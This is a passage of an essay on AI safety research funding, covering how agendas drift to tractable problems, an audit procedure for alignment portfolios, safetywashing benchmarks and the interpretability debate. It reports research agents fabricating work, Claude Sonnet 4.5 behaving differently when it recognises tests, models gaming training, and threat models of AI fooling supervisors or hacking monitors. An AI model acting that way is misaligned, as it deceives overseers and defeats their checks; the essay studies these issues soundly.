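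This resembles Campbell's law more than tractability substitution, since the models tried to raise their score without switching to another problem. But the exaggeration is relevant to both, because if agents also overstate what their work contributes, funders will find claims about transfer even harder to check.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) found the same weakness on a larger scale. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper, along with conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

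In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 work for six days on each of two questions from unpublished papers. The first was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, which is close to alignment research. The second was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The papers' human authors then graded the results.

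Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports that the AI system did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments, caught its own fabrications and didn't game its scores. The authors still gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6. It had settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't backtrack when a method failed, so its conclusions kept narrowing until they meant very little. *智能的边界* (科技小蘑菇, 2026) adds that reviewers criticised it for drawing general conclusions from a few failed tests, and that it spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

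The shrinking conclusions are a small-scale version of drift. When the system couldn't answer a question, it ended up answering an easier one. This wouldn't count as tractability substitution, because the system also reduced its claims, but a research programme built from such papers could still produce many true results without answering its original question. Kirgis and colleagues tested only one system on two questions, and some researchers told Nature Portfolio, in an article that Huxiu republished, that tighter controls on the system would fix some of the problems.

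Agents seem more dependable when they can check results by running code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Overall, the agents were reliable checkers but had few new ideas. Most of the experiments used fairly small language models, which made every result checkable, but the findings may not hold for larger models.

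### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

One result from October 2026 suggests the opposite. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

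So agents have some research judgment, and it is improving fast. This could help on a target problem, where a team may be able to run only a few experiments. But the researchers set the tasks, and choosing good experiments for a given question is a different skill from choosing the question.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested how well AI models choose questions and design studies in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. The streetlight effect concerns which questions researchers choose, so for now better study design could just help them get through badly chosen problems faster.

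### When AI makes the hard problem easy

On the other hand, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that most sensible people had left alone, so researchers may no longer have a reason to avoid some target problems.

AI also removes some of the pressures that push people away from hard problems. An agent doesn't need tenure, and it won't move to technical governance after a discouraging year, as Wentworth's Alice did. Agents are also easy to redirect, as Agora's researchers found when they pointed theirs to neglected approaches. Software can log everything an agent tries, so later attempts can draw on a full record of earlier failures.

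However, companies train agents on scored tasks, which favours some skills much as grant renewals favour some researchers. A funder can order an agent to work on the target problem, but the agent may be much worse at it than at the kinds of tasks it was trained on.

The Riemann hypothesis also had a convenient form. Mathematicians had stated it exactly, and checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A correct proof settles the question, whatever the motives or abilities of whoever wrote it. Some alignment problems have part of this form:

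| Alignment problem | What researchers can check | What the check leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proving an exact conjecture in alignment theory | Every step of the proof | Whether its definitions describe real AI systems |
| Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor | Its answers to questions where researchers know the truth and the supervisor doesn't | What happens when nobody knows the truth |
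| Controlling a model that may be misaligned | How many staged attempts at sabotage a monitor catches | Attempts that the testers didn't think of |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Whether a method fails in cases that people understand | Whether the model is honest in cases they don't |
| Aligning systems far beyond human ability | Very little until such systems exist | Most of the problem |

The middle column shows where an automated alignment programme could most easily start, because agents could run thousands of trials without waiting for a person to judge each one. Much of the target problem is in the last column. Wei Dai's illegible problems may not appear in the table at all, since nobody can score an answer to a question people haven't yet recognised.

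AI can still help with the last column by finding counterexamples. Nobody knows how to confirm that a method for eliciting a model's latent knowledge will always work, but one clear case in which the model's answer contradicts that knowledge would show that the method doesn't. Agents could search for such cases continuously, and they are already better at checking work than originating it. Researchers would still have to find out whether the whole idea had failed or only one version of it. The system tested by Kirgis and colleagues handled that distinction badly.

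Some alignment researchers justify work on present systems by saying that near-term AI will help solve the harder problem. On this evidence, that hope is reasonable for problems that someone can state exactly, but weaker for problems that still need a good definition or a judgment about which question matters. Results on METR's evaluation task suggest that models are improving at the second kind of work too, but one year's change on one task is not enough to support a forecast.

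AI could also weaken the effect by freeing people for other work. If agents can make the maps, the mapping teams can go back to warnings. That division of labour is sensible, but someone has to move the money, and a researcher who can now publish three times as much by continuing the same work has little reason to switch. At AI companies, much also depends on how they divide computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had planned to check that division at Anthropic, but the company dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

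## How could one detect it in an alignment portfolio?

A funder cannot directly observe how much a project on today's AI models will help with far more capable ones, but it can check the three conditions for tractability substitution using records of where the project's researchers go, what they publish and what they promised. The programme's documents show whether the stated goal has changed. The procedure below tests whether effort moved because another problem yielded results, and a further set of questions tests whether the new work contributes as much as its backers claim. The procedure is a proposal, not an established audit method.

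### Tracking effort

1. List the target problems and give each a weight before looking at anyone's progress.
2. Map every project to the problem it would help solve.
3. Record how much effort goes to each problem every year.
4. Ask whether recent visible output on a problem predicts growth in effort better than the problem's weight does.

A problem's weight is the share of the mission's value that would come from solving it. It leaves out tractability, which enters the calculation later. Weights should be set before reviewing the research, because someone who has just read ten impressive papers on a problem may come to think it more important. A funder can ask several people to set weights separately, average the answers and keep a dated list. It can revise the weights later if it records why. Good results are a reason to raise the estimate of a problem's tractability, but not its weight.

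Project titles are a poor guide for mapping projects to problems, because a title can stay the same while the work changes. The charity-funded team that ended up testing chatbots for companies could have kept its old title throughout. Two people who don't know how much each project has published can map the projects independently, and how often they disagree shows how precise the mapping is. They need to be able to split a project between problems or assign it to none.

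A funder can measure effort in people or money, as long as it uses the same measure throughout. Measuring in money makes work on current models look larger, because that work uses more computing power.

### An invented fund

Suppose a fund supports 100 researchers working on three problems. Problem A is eliciting latent knowledge (which Wentworth's Alice gave up on), B is detecting deception, and C is keeping AI systems willing to accept correction.

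| Problem | Weight | Researchers in year 1 | Researchers in year 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 40 | 15 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 25 |

If *w* is a problem's weight and *e* is its share of effort, both in percent, the gap between them across the portfolio is

½ Σ |*e* − *w*|.

With 100 researchers, this is the number who would have to switch problems for effort to match the weights. It was (10 + 10 + 0)/2 = 10 in year 1 and (35 + 40 + 5)/2 = 40 in year 6.

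Suppose also that in year 1 each researcher published an average of 0.2 papers on A, 1.5 on B and 0.5 on C. The changes in staffing followed the same order as output, with B gaining 30 people, C losing 5 and A losing 25. The fund's weights would have predicted the opposite, because A started 10 points short of its weight and should have grown, while B should have shrunk.

Three problems would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, so a real test needs more problems and more years. The fund could then fit an equation such as

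growth in effort = *β* × output per researcher + *γ* × (*w* − *e*),

with output taken from the year before the growth and both quantities put on the same scale. A large *β* and a *γ* near zero would suggest that people follow results rather than the fund's priorities.

That still wouldn't make the move a mistake, because a problem on which people make fast progress may deserve more of them. Suppose B is six times as productive as A, meaning that doubling the effort on B solves six times as large a share of the problem, and C is twice as productive as A. With the logarithmic returns Kwa assumes, one more researcher adds value in proportion to a problem's weight times its productivity, divided by the number of people already working on it. The total value is highest when this figure is the same for all three problems, so each problem's ideal share of researchers is proportional to its weight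 times its productivity. That gives 50 × 1 = 50 for A, 20 × 6 = 120 for B and 30 × 2 = 60 for C, or about 22, 52 and 26 percent of the researchers. Measured against those shares, the gap fell from 22 in year 1 to about 8 in year 6, so moving people to B improved the fund's portfolio.

But the sixfold figure comes from tests that researchers on B can run, such as catching chatbots told to lie. Perhaps only a quarter of that progress counts toward detecting deception by systems that know much more than the testers. In that case, B's real productivity is 1.5, the ideal shares are 36, 21 and 43 percent, and the gap rose from 13 to 39.

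| Transfer on B | Ideal shares of A, B and C | Gap in year 1 | Gap in year 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 22, 52, 26 | 22 | 8 |
| 75% | 25, 45, 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 50% | 29, 35, 35 | 11 | 25 |
| 25% | 36, 21, 43 | 13 | 39 |

The same staffing record reflects an improvement if transfer is above 75 percent and a deterioration if it is below. The example assumes that all progress on A and C counts, and it depends on the shape of the returns. If returns didn't diminish, the fund should put everyone on B when transfer is 100 percent and everyone on C when it is 25 percent. With or without diminishing returns, the fund can't tell from staffing alone whether it has done well, so it also has to find out how much transfer there is.

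### Asking about transfer

One way to start is to ask what anyone would do differently if a project succeeded completely. For example, if a lie detector caught 99 percent of the lies told by today's chatbots, a company might use it to monitor its products, which is a real benefit. But the detector probably transfers poorly to systems that outperform their testers if nobody can name a project on such systems that the fund would start, stop or redesign because of it. People doing early theoretical work often can't name such a decision either, so it is fairer to ask them what research would come next and why it has to wait for this work.

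Most feasible projects also rest on a simplifying assumption. For the lie detector, the assumption is that the testers know the truth. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that tasks people can easily oversee may be unusually favourable to alignment methods and so hide how those methods fail. A funder can ask a team which simplification it intends to drop and who will do that work. A named person with a grant is a better answer than "the field", and the funder can check two years later whether that person is still working on it.

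UK AISI's own work on debate gives an example of a good answer. In some debates, a dishonest AI system can quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute. The team is optimistic about fixing this but expects that a fix may require strict assumptions about stability, roughly that small changes to an answer don't overturn the result. It lists relaxing those assumptions as part of the research.

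The funder can also compare final reports with proposals. A team might propose to detect deception in superhuman systems and report three years later that it detected scripted lies in two small models. One such drop doesn't show that the team did anything wrong, because funders tend to back teams that overestimated what they could achieve, even if nobody exaggerates. The funder can learn more by checking whether claims shrink more on B than on A and C, and by reading the team's next proposal. If that proposal returns to superhuman systems without new evidence, the team is still using the larger claim to raise money.

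People who left the hard problem are another source of evidence. In the example, problem A lost 25 researchers. Suppose 10 moved to B, 8 left the field and 7 kept working on A for another employer. Then only 18 stopped working on A. If the ten who moved to B would return for a five-year grant, the obstacle is funding. If they had worked out why every known approach fails, the fund should lower its estimate of A's tractability and publish what they learned. The fund should ask people why they left soon after they leave, before they get attached to a new explanation.

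### Does a safety score just track capability?

Alignment projects often report progress as a score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. If more capable models score higher anyway, a rising score is poor evidence that safety research has achieved anything. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checks how often this happens. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

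The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores into a single capability score, weighting the tests so that the models differed as much as possible. This capability score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the test scores. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test, after reversing the scores on some tests so that higher always meant safer. The correlation is 100 percent when the two rankings are identical and −100 percent when one is the reverse of the other.

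| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
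| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the correlation between maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is 81.5 percent. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability.

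A high correlation suggests that the problem, as the test measures it, will shrink as companies build better models, so a safety funder can probably do more good elsewhere. It doesn't show that the target problem will go away on its own, because a model can do well on ETHICS by knowing what people consider right, whether or not it acts that way. A strongly negative correlation means the problem gets worse as models improve, which may be a good reason to fund work on it. A correlation near zero shows only that the test measures something other than capability, which could be noise.

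The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of problem. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards models for being right, so its correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test was 95.5 percent. A measure that isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

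A safety method could still improve a given model, because these comparisons are only between models. To check, a team can keep the model fixed and compare its score with and without the method. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such norms, because those in other areas have dropped them, but a funder can make the comparison a condition of the grant. The QuALITY figure also needs care because it describes how well models answer the questions, while an oversight experiment should measure how much a method helps a weaker supervisor judge the answers.

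Ren and colleagues think safetywashing happens in several ways, such as when researchers present capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. It can also happen against a test designer's wishes. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a version with unambiguous questions that its designers included only for comparison. Google DeepMind has reported scores on this version as a safety result, although their correlation with capability is 76.8 percent.

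The paper discussed in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), says that tests with a high correlation and a high "slope" are the easiest to misuse. A reader of the post could not find a definition of slope in the paper's methods section. Correlation shows whether better models score higher, and slope presumably shows how much higher. The distinction is useful because if a safety score follows capability perfectly but rises by only one point, waiting for better models won't solve the problem.

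Later work supports the basic idea but makes the test harder to use. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether models under pressure state falsehoods that contradict what they otherwise say they believe. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 87.3 percent with accuracy and −59.9 percent with honesty. A funder relying on an accuracy test would have seen progress while this measure of honesty tended to get worse.

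In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether it was unsafe. Models' R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge when recognising unsafe and harmless records counted equally, but only 0.16 when the harmless records alone counted. The same answers could therefore suggest that R-Judge largely tracks general capability or that it barely does, depending on the scoring. The number of models also mattered, as the correlation for harmless records alone was 0.85 among the first nine models tested.

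Another of their benchmarks, AgentHarm, asks agents to carry out harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models in their main comparison but the second-lowest score on a hard science test, so it may have been incompetent rather than unwilling. Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge among seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared among 18 (+0.02). When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A funder should therefore ask for results on many models and choose the models itself.

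A score can be independent of capability and still miss the target problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81 percent) tested only for known risks that their designers had defined in advance. Only two could reveal entirely unforeseen risks. Tests for known risks are easier to write, and some of those risks are the most urgent. But researchers who measure a portfolio only by such tests will tend to find progress on the problems people already understood.

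### Mapping the actual field

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) attempts the mapping step for the whole field. It lists 13 core problems, taken from a 2023 post by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple, and counts the research agendas that could help with each. An agenda here is a line of research that may span many papers and organisations.

| Problem | Agendas |
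| --- | --- |
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence could hack the software that monitors it | 13 |
| AI systems have reasons to resist correction or shutdown | 6 |
| Plans good enough to prevent a catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand | 0 |

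The other seven problems have between one and eight agendas each. These counts don't show that specifying values gets four times as much effort as corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction or shutdown), mainly because agendas differ so much in size.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the full survey behind these counts, estimates how many people work on most agendas. Of the six it links to corrigibility, three have 1 to 10 people each, one has 5, one has 5 to 10, and one has no estimate. All six also address other problems, and two address five problems each. If each agenda divides its time equally among its problems, the five with estimates supply the equivalent of about 3 to 16 full-time researchers for corrigibility. More than 500 people work on what the survey calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour through training. The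 survey lists no core problem for that entry, so its largest group doesn't appear in the table.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety also links agendas to problems generously. Its *Methodology* explains that the links are the reviewers' best guess about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded. They therefore leave out the agenda's chance of success and show little about whether its results would transfer. For example, the survey links tests of whether current models deceive people to the problem of a superintelligence fooling its supervisors. That link may be right, but a funder would want to know how much of the problem such tests could solve.

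Output counts can also mislead. The survey lists 19 outputs from at most 20 people across two of the corrigibility agendas, and 57 from more than 100 people trying to attack and break current models. The corrigibility researchers look more productive per person, the opposite of what the streetlight effect would predict. But the survey lists only some of each agenda's outputs, and many of those on corrigibility are forum posts, which may do little for a researcher looking for a university job. A funder testing whether output attracts effort has to count the kinds of output that employers and other funders reward.

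The survey also can't show whether effort has moved. Its categories change every year, and it grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, partly because more effort went into the search. It reports that each entry got only about two hours of work. To use it for the procedure, someone would have to set weights for the 13 problems, keep the categories fixed for several years, and count people instead of agendas.

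### False alarms, missed cases and gaming

The procedure can raise a false alarm when a fund counts only its own researchers. Suppose another funder pays 60 people to work on problem A. Together, the two funds have 75 researchers on A, 60 on B and 25 on C, and the gap from the original weights falls from 40 to 17.5. The first fund may have been right to leave A to the other funder.

Errors in the mapping can have a similar effect. If ten of the 60 researchers counted under B work on A, the gap is 30 instead of 40. Effort may also move for a reason unrelated to output, such as the release of a model that outsiders can study for the first time. Or B may have to come before A, as the landslide maps had to come before the sensors to show where to put them. In that case the fund should be able to say what result will end the first stage.

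Missed cases are more worrying, because nothing prompts anyone to look again. Researchers can drift within a problem without changing their label. If fifteen people working on "eliciting latent knowledge" all switch to questions with known answers, the staffing table won't show it. The gap also won't grow for a fund that started on easy problems and stayed there. Problems that nobody has recognised, like Wei Dai's illegible ones, aren't on the list, so they have no weight.

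Once grants depend on these tests, people will learn to pass them. Fund staff can choose weights that match the current portfolio, which brings the gap to zero. Applicants can promise less, so their claims never shrink, or name a colleague who will supposedly remove the simplifying assumption. A team can make a safety test look independent of capability by adding noise to it.

Some metrics give a good score to a program that ignores its input. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with how often it is right when it calls a record unsafe. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this beat five of 21 real models, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A funder can detect this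 problem by asking what a constant answer or a random guess would score.

Gaming is a smaller risk if the tests only decide which projects get a closer look. Someone outside the fund can set the weights, and the fund can check a random sample of projects in detail, including some that passed. This costs money, so a small fund might do it only every three years.

### What to do about a positive result

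Even a clear warning doesn't justify moving everyone back. In the invented fund, the ideal number of researchers on B is 52 if transfer is 100 percent and 21 if it is 25 percent. A fund that can't tell which is right could aim for the midpoint between the two ideal portfolios, with about 29 people on A, 37 on B and 34 on C. That would put it about 15 points from the ideal in either case, compared with either 8 or 39 points now. It could make the change over several years by giving more of its new grants to A and C. Meanwhile, it could run the cheapest check on transfer, such as trying B's methods, unchanged, on a newer model.

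The fund's other steps depend on why people left, as in the landslide programme. It might offer longer grants, like those of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, or stop counting publications. If it decides that B is the better use of money, it should openly change its stated goal to detecting deception in current models.

UK AISI's alignment team gives another reason why people neglect important problems. The most useful project depends on what everyone else is doing, so researchers have trouble seeing which problem most needs solving next, and they choose ones that are theoretically appealing or "empirically tractable" instead. If that is right, patience won't help much unless people also have a map of what is missing.

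The team draws such maps as safety case sketches. A safety case is the argument a developer would have to make to show that a system is safe, and a sketch marks the parts that nobody can yet support. Its sketch for debate needs four claims to hold:

- Training has taught the AI system to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the system plays it well.
- The system behaves much the same after release.
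- Being correct most of the time is enough for safety.

Each claim leads to problems that specialists can work on. For instance, a model could undermine the first claim by deliberately avoiding certain behaviours during training so that training can't reinforce them. The fourth fails where a single dishonest answer could do great harm. A funder can ask which claim a project supports and what would still be missing if it succeeded, which makes a vague argument about transfer much easier to check. One commenter on the agenda didn't expect debate to work, but thought many of the subproblems would be useful anyway. Such problems are a good hedge for a funder unsure which overall plan is right.

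UK AISI has also used problem lists to direct funding. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that published research questions arranged by academic discipline. UK AISI said it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. One list, *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, asks researchers to turn conceptual problems into measurable tasks, such as assessing AI on work that people lack the expertise or time to judge. This is a way to make important problems tractable, and it resembles the quarry in the landslide programme.

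The lists drew more than 800 applications to UK AISI from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and chose 60. According to its *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), credits £5.6 million of the funding to OpenAI.

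These figures show that a funder can get many researchers to apply for work on problems it considers neglected. They don't yet show progress on those problems, and the approach could create new streetlights. For example, a mathematician may prove a clean theorem about debate without anyone checking whether its assumptions hold for real models. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* cautions that some topics have more detail largely because UK AISI's teams or their collaborators have worked on them, not because they matter more. Applicants who pick the best-described questions will therefore cluster around existing work.

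UK AISI selected applications for relevance to its goals, but also for feasibility and actionability, which favours tractable problems. It then helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their theory of change, their account of how the project would lead to the intended benefit. That should improve the projects, but it also makes their claims about transfer more persuasive. Anyone who later checks whether those claims shrank should compare the final reports with both the original and the revised applications.

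UK AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Many of the new researchers came from fields such as economics and cognitive science, where they can easily find other work. As with the people who left problem A, UK AISI could ask the 60 teams in a few years whether they are still working on the gap they were funded to fill and, if not, where they went.

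## What do the tests say about interpretability research?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes by studying the numbers inside it, not just its output. The field is a good case for trying out the detection tests because Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly changed course in 2025 and explained why.

Interpretability research originally aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. If this worked, a model could not easily hide a bad goal by behaving well during tests. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described his group's research as a foundation for later work. The group was concentrating on superposition and had left other obstacles, such as the size of modern models, for later.

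### How sparse autoencoders work

As a language model processes text, it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers would like to read concepts from this list, but a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that the model stores more concepts than it has numbers. Each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and only a few concepts are present at once. An activation **x** is then a sum

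**x** = Σ *a*ⱼ**f**ⱼ,

where **f**ⱼ is the direction of concept *j* and *a*ⱼ, which is usually zero, is how strongly the concept is present.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover this sum:

1. An encoder turns **x** into a much longer list of strengths *z*ⱼ, most of them zero.
2. A decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction **d**ⱼ and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, **x̂**.
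3. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λΣ|*z*ⱼ|. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions, and λ sets the balance.
4. Researchers look at the texts that activate each learned direction, or "feature", and guess what it represents.

In one typical case, the autoencoder describes activations of 2,304 numbers using 73,728 possible features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time.

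An autoencoder can reconstruct an activation well without identifying the right features. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reproduce the activation exactly by adding 3 of the first to 4 of the second, or by using 5 of the third. Training favours the third direction alone because its strength of 5 is lower than the combined 7 of the other two, even if the model had combined two concepts.

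Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check against, so researchers scored autoencoders on how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few active features they needed. These scores made it easy to produce visible output. A computer could calculate them without human judgment, and any design with a smaller error for the same number of active features counted as an improvement. A researcher could also train a modest autoencoder in about 12 hours on one chip. Researchers produced a series of these improved designs.

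### DeepMind's comparison

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders helped with the practical task of detecting when a user wants help doing harm, even if the prompt includes a jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards).

They compared autoencoders with a much simpler tool, the linear probe. A linear probe learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in an activation, and flags a prompt if the weighted sum is high enough. An autoencoder probe uses one or a few of the autoencoder's features instead of those numbers. The team expected the autoencoder probe to handle unfamiliar prompts better, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

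The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 1,014 similar prompts and on 3,850 from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat dangerous-sounding text in capitals. Each probe's score was the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training examples and familiar prompts, and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, they scored nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

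The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the probes' scores by about 0.002 on prompts similar to the training prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstructions had lost useful information.

The autoencoders did help the team notice that only the harmless examples in its data contained questions. Fixing this flaw probably helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should have outperformed the probe, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They mention a study of biology-related misuse in which autoencoders did slightly better.

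In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions from many more datasets, though two of the five authors also worked on DeepMind's comparison. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong enough simple method to compare with. After these and other negative results, DeepMind's team cut back its basic research on autoencoders.

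Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that the usual scores could be misleading. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each captured about 71 percent of the variation, but three found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth found 43 percent. When every feature was equally common, the fourth design found nearly all of them, so the failure may not be inherent in the method.

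They also trained autoencoders on real models while keeping some parts at or near random values. In one version, each direction started at random and could turn by at most about 37 degrees. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, while normal ones scored 0.90. For making targeted edits to a model's knowledge, the restricted ones scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. The scores therefore barely distinguish normal autoencoders from much cruder ones. This doesn't show that normal autoencoders learn nothing, because a turn of 37 degrees leaves room for the restricted ones to learn something too.

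### The pragmatic position

In December 2025 the team's leader, Neel Nanda, and his colleagues explained their new approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They said they had made "significant tactical errors" by spending much of 2024 judging autoencoders on reconstruction and sparsity instead of on how well they performed useful tasks.

They now start from the goal of making artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, go well for the world. They pick an intermediate goal that would help, which they call a North Star, and then a proxy task they can measure on present models. A proxy task is good if success on it would persuade them that they were closer to the North Star. They try the simplest methods first, even ones that don't involve a model's internals. If they are exploring out of curiosity, they aim for a promising sign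 within about two weeks, and they drop the idea if they can't find a task to validate it.

Their main example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, a technique called steering, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

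The North Star here is to stop future models from acting differently when people test them, and Sonnet 4.5 stands in for those models. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused some of the misbehaviour, though they doubt this. They also warn that a team can overfit to a proxy. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark of such cases but miss careful deception.

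### The case for full understanding

Four days later, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that when a safety method works for unknown reasons, nobody can tell when it will stop working. He thinks a method people understand is more likely to keep working on very different models, or at least to fail with some warning.

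Gao argues that progress toward the ambitious aim can be measured. Researchers can check whether they have found a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behaviour, by disabling everything else and seeing whether the behaviour survives. The circuit researchers found for one simple behaviour in 2022 included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

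But the group did this by training new models designed to be easier to understand. Gao guesses that the approach can be extended to existing models. He also says that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures he can think of. Researchers have little incentive to adopt stricter measures, because their results would look no more impressive than those of earlier papers with looser standards.

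One critic replied that no person could fully understand a large model, because it contains too much detail. The critic saw little difference between the pragmatic approach and an "ambitious" one that aims only to understand models better than before. Another commenter thought pragmatic methods could ultimately achieve less, because developers who use a warning sign to improve a model also make the model more likely to hide that sign.

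Richard Ngo, in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected to choosing research by its expected impact. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. Some of Nanda's evidence supports this objection. Researchers studying the "assistant" character that chatbots adopt spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding something useful, and might have failed if they had started with a proxy task. Nanda and colleagues agree that part of the field should do open-ended research, but think too many people already prefer it.

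### Both approaches in 2026

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the pragmatic approach had 30 to 60 full-time researchers by the end of 2025. DeepMind's team has since done more work on how models behave. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, it took versions of two Gemini models that had only learned to predict text and trained them to imitate example answers. The resulting models behaved much like the released versions on safety tests, even though the released versions had also received other training. DeepMind learned where to intervene without needing to look inside the models.

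New tools have also made internals easier to read. Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens, which finds the internal pattern that makes a model more likely to output a given word later. Researchers can use it to list words that the model is disposed to output but hasn't. Nanda reproduced some of Anthropic's findings on another model and has since co-written posts on an improved lens and on WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions that tests how well such tools work.

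Researchers haven't abandoned autoencoders either. DeepMind released a new collection of them less than three weeks after announcing its pragmatic approach. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, that autoencoders are poor at acting on concepts researchers already know but good at discovering ones they don't. If so, the harmful-prompt test didn't measure what autoencoders are good at.

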